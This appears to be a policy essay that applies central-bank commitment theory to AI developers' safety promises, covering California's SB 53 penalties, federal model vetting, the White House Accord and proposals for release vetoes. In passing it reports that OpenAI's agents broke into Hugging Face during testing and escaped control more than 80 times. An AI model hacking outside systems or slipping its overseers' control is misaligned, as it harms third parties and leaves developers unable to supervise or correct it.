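Outsiders can't rely on a developer's promise if the developer would lose more by keeping it than by losing their trust, however carefully they check its record. They then need someone else to make the release decision, or a larger penalty for breaking the promise. Monetary economists proposed both solutions after Kydland and Prescott explained why sincere promises can fail.

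### A stricter official or a contract

Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested that a government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In Barro and Gordon's example, a bank that shares the public's views and chooses freely ends up with inflation of 10 and a loss of 50. If the banker minds inflation five times as much, inflation falls to 2 and so does the public's loss. A banker who cared only about inflation would deliver zero. But Rogoff's economy also has shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, and that banker would accept any amount of unemployment to keep inflation down. The best choice is therefore someone who is stricter than the public but still gives some weight to unemployment.

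An AI developer could give the final decision on releases to someone who cares more about public harm than its chief executive does. Suppose a release would earn the developer an extra 150 and cause expected harm of 400, 40 of which would fall on the developer. The chief executive, who counts only the developer's share of the harm, would go ahead. A safety officer who counts half of all the harm would wait, because 200 is more than the 150 gained. But an officer who ignored the benefits of a release altogether would also block urgent repairs.

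The officer needs the power to refuse, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Carl Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, kept the banker's preferences the same and changed the payoff. In the same example, each extra point of surprise inflation is worth 10 to the banker. A contract that deducts 10 for every point of inflation cancels that gain, so the banker chooses zero inflation. This banker still cares about unemployment as much as the public does, and so responds sensibly to shocks.

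A developer could write such a contract for its executives, cutting their pay if they skipped a release gate. But Walsh's penalty works because it matches the gain from breaking the rule. The gain from skipping a gate might be 2 for one release and 150 for another, and outsiders rarely know how large it is. A penalty that took away whatever the company earned from the breach would come closer to Walsh's than a fixed fine would.

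### Who holds the delegator to its word

Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that such contracts only move the problem to the government that writes them. Once people expect low inflation, that government would gain from unexpectedly high inflation. It has a reason not to enforce the penalty, and people who understand this won't believe the contract.

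The objection applies even more strongly inside a company. A chief executive who can dismiss the safety officer still makes the decision, as Erdoğan did in Turkey. A board can also rewrite a pay contract, much as BP's managers removed safety work from the bonus formula at Texas City.

Moving the decision outside the company helps if the new decision-maker is less tempted to release a dangerous model or slower to change its mind. A government doesn't collect a developer's profits, and a legislature usually needs months to repeal a law. But a government may want a powerful model for its own military, or fear that a delay would help China. Outsiders then have to judge the government's credibility as well as the developer's.

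### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments limited this group to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

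Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, publish a required document or report a safety incident. The amount depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

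The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). In September, The Midas Project complained about missing risk tiers. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over either complaint.

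Bonta did sue OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but he relied on older laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has found (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

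SB 53 didn't cover the break-in, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But California's unfair competition law lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

### Thirteen minutes of revenue

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That is about $109 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 equals roughly 13 minutes of revenue.

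A fine F adds to what a developer loses when outsiders discover a breach. If every discovered breach leads to a fine, the developer keeps its gate only if

c ≤ q[δV/(1 − δ) + F].

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about it. If a delay of that length cost OpenAI 5% of its revenue for those days, it would lose about $147 million. That is close to the gate cost of 150 in the earlier examples, so those figures can be read as millions of dollars. With V at 10 and δ at 0.9, the most a developer would give up to keep its gate is as follows, in millions of dollars.

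| Chance of discovery | No fine | Fine of 1 | Fine of 10 | Fine needed to protect a gate costing 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 91 | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 45 | 45.5 | 50 | 210 |
| 20% | 18 | 18.2 | 20 | 660 |

The fine makes almost no difference to the decision about a valuable model, and restoring the original maximum of $10 million wouldn't change that. An attorney general might reach a larger total by counting many separate violations, but it would take 60 to change the decision, even if they were certain to be discovered. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the maximum penalty of $1 million.

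Other parts of the law may matter more. Raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 50% would raise the limit by $27 million even without a fine. ZwillGen, a law firm, explains that the act prohibits developers from stopping covered employees from reporting violations. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from this protection, although they may also see what happens inside a company.

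The fine could deter a developer from skipping the tests for a small, low-stakes update. If skipping them saved $50,000, a 10% chance of the full penalty would be enough. But the penalty depends on severity. If a harmless omission led to a fine of only $50,000, the same 10% chance would mean an expected loss of $5,000, and the developer would skip the tests unless it also feared losing trust.

If the fine does deter violations at low stakes, outsiders will learn less from a developer's record. An opportunist that used to pass 90% of the low-stakes gates might now pass 97% to avoid being fined. In the earlier calculation, that change made twenty passes almost worthless as evidence. The public would still benefit from better testing of minor releases, but SB 53 could improve developers' records on those releases while doing almost nothing to make their promises about dangerous models more credible.

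OpenAI could lose much more in Bonta's suit. According to Boone, Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous. Taking those profits would work more like Walsh's contract, because the penalty would grow with the gain. But it would be difficult to prove which profits came from a risky test, and the case could take years.

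### The reward for vague rules

Legislators left the content of each framework largely to the developer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." It is much harder to catch a developer breaking a vague promise, such as to run suitable tests at suitable times, than a specific one, such as to finish a named test ten days before every release.

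If a developer makes 50 releases a year and misses a precise deadline on 4% of them, it risks two penalties a year, which it can avoid by deleting the deadline. Developers who make the most checkable promises therefore face the greatest risk of penalties, even though outsiders need such promises to build up a record.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how vague wording can help a developer. According to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), published on the website Intelligibberish, OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was ambiguous but argued that it required extra safeguards only for models with a kind of autonomy that its tests hadn't found in this one. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, complained that OpenAI was citing the ambiguity instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan.

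We can't yet conclude that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs before the governor signed the bill, and Karnofsky was already pressing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025. Developers also have a reason to be precise, because customers and governments may not trust a framework that permits anything.

Legislators could weaken developers' incentive to make few or vague promises by specifying what every framework must contain, such as test dates and a definition of the models it covers. They could also require courts to interpret ambiguous wording against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Bonta's public nuisance claim doesn't add to this incentive, because it is based on the danger OpenAI allegedly created. His claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on what the company had promised, so it may lead other companies to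 promise less.

### Federal tests and the White House Accord

The federal government has begun to examine models itself. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a process for vetting leading models up to 30 days before release. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly states that the process isn't a licence. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies reviewed a draft on August 4, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

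Government testers may find dangers that a developer missed or preferred not to mention. But if they don't publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a model released after review passed a demanding test or an easy one. Testing a model shortly before its public release also can't prevent earlier incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own experiments.

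The government can override a developer's decision to release a model. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned. This is the clearest case so far of an outsider overriding such a decision. It provides little evidence of Anthropic's own commitment, since the company had no choice. Other developers also can't learn from it what would get their models blocked.

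The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on the six companies that signed it on September 29 to police themselves. According to Basu, the one-page accord calls for four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

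The Accord adds no fine for breaches to the inequality. It could still make breaches easier to discover, if the auditors have good access and can publish what they find. The companies might also keep their promises for fear of stricter rules, since the text refers to future laws and the White House was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026)). That threat is weak against any single company, because a new law would also bind its rivals, so a company that broke its promises would not fall behind them as a result.

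### A power to block

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a stronger arrangement modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk.

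Such a power would take the decision away from the company with the most to gain from a release. It could also reduce what the company loses by waiting. If 100 of the 150 it would lose comes from falling behind rivals, a rule that also holds back those rivals would cut the loss to 50. The developer would then keep its gate even without a fine, because breaking it would lose trust worth 90. Blocking a single model wouldn't reduce the loss this way if rivals could still release theirs, and American law doesn't bind foreign developers.

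McCallum's objection applies fully here, because a government that badly wants progress may not use its veto. On the day he announced the Accord, Trump also vowed not to "stifle" AI. A government might also use its veto against a company it dislikes. Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether officials treated companies alike. Rogoff's warning about excessive strictness also applies, because a regulator that gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products will tend to block too much. Amodei complains that drug regulators typically take seven or eight years, partly because they assume that most candidate drugs won't work.

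A power over releases also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation also cover embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

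Asking for regulation is weak evidence of commitment. A developer that sincerely wants to slow down but fears its rivals would ask for a law that binds everyone. An opportunist would ask for the same law if it expected the law to hurt its rivals more, or not to pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a comprehensive federal bill, which was still before Congress in mid-November (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

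### How regulators use a record

No regulator can examine every release closely, so it has to decide whom to watch. Winston Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, showed how a regulator can use past conduct to get more compliance from small fines. It rarely inspects companies with good records and often inspects those it has caught breaking rules. One reason companies then comply is to stay in the group it rarely inspects.

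Closer inspection could cost an AI developer more than SB 53's fine. If a breach led to full inspections of the developer's next ten releases, and each inspection cost it $3 million by delaying a product, the total loss would be about $18 million in present value. A good record on minor releases would then earn the developer lighter inspection, which it could lose after a breach. The regulator would still have to check trusted developers occasionally and review every dangerous model.

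Officials already respond to past conduct in this way. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 states jointly demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, California subpoenaed the company and said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But these officials were responding to a serious incident rather than late paperwork. Regulators who judged developers by how promptly they published system cards would repeat the mistake of the inspectors who judged Texas City by its injury rate.

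Courts and insurers may also use a developer's record. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary safety standards already matter in American negligence law, because judges ask what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, even though most owners didn't carry one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. If several AI developers routinely run an inexpensive safety test, a developer that skips it may likewise struggle to defend the omission. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear power, which found that thorough risk-management records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

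Liability may deter a developer less effectively from catastrophic releases than from moderately dangerous ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. Nuclear operators face the same problem, and in 1957 Congress capped their liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

Laws also depend on developers' honesty, because regulators get much of their information from the companies. Under SB 53, developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A regulator deciding whether to block a model would have the same problem and far less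 time to resolve it. The regulator would have to judge the developer's latest test results partly by the accuracy of the developer's earlier ones.
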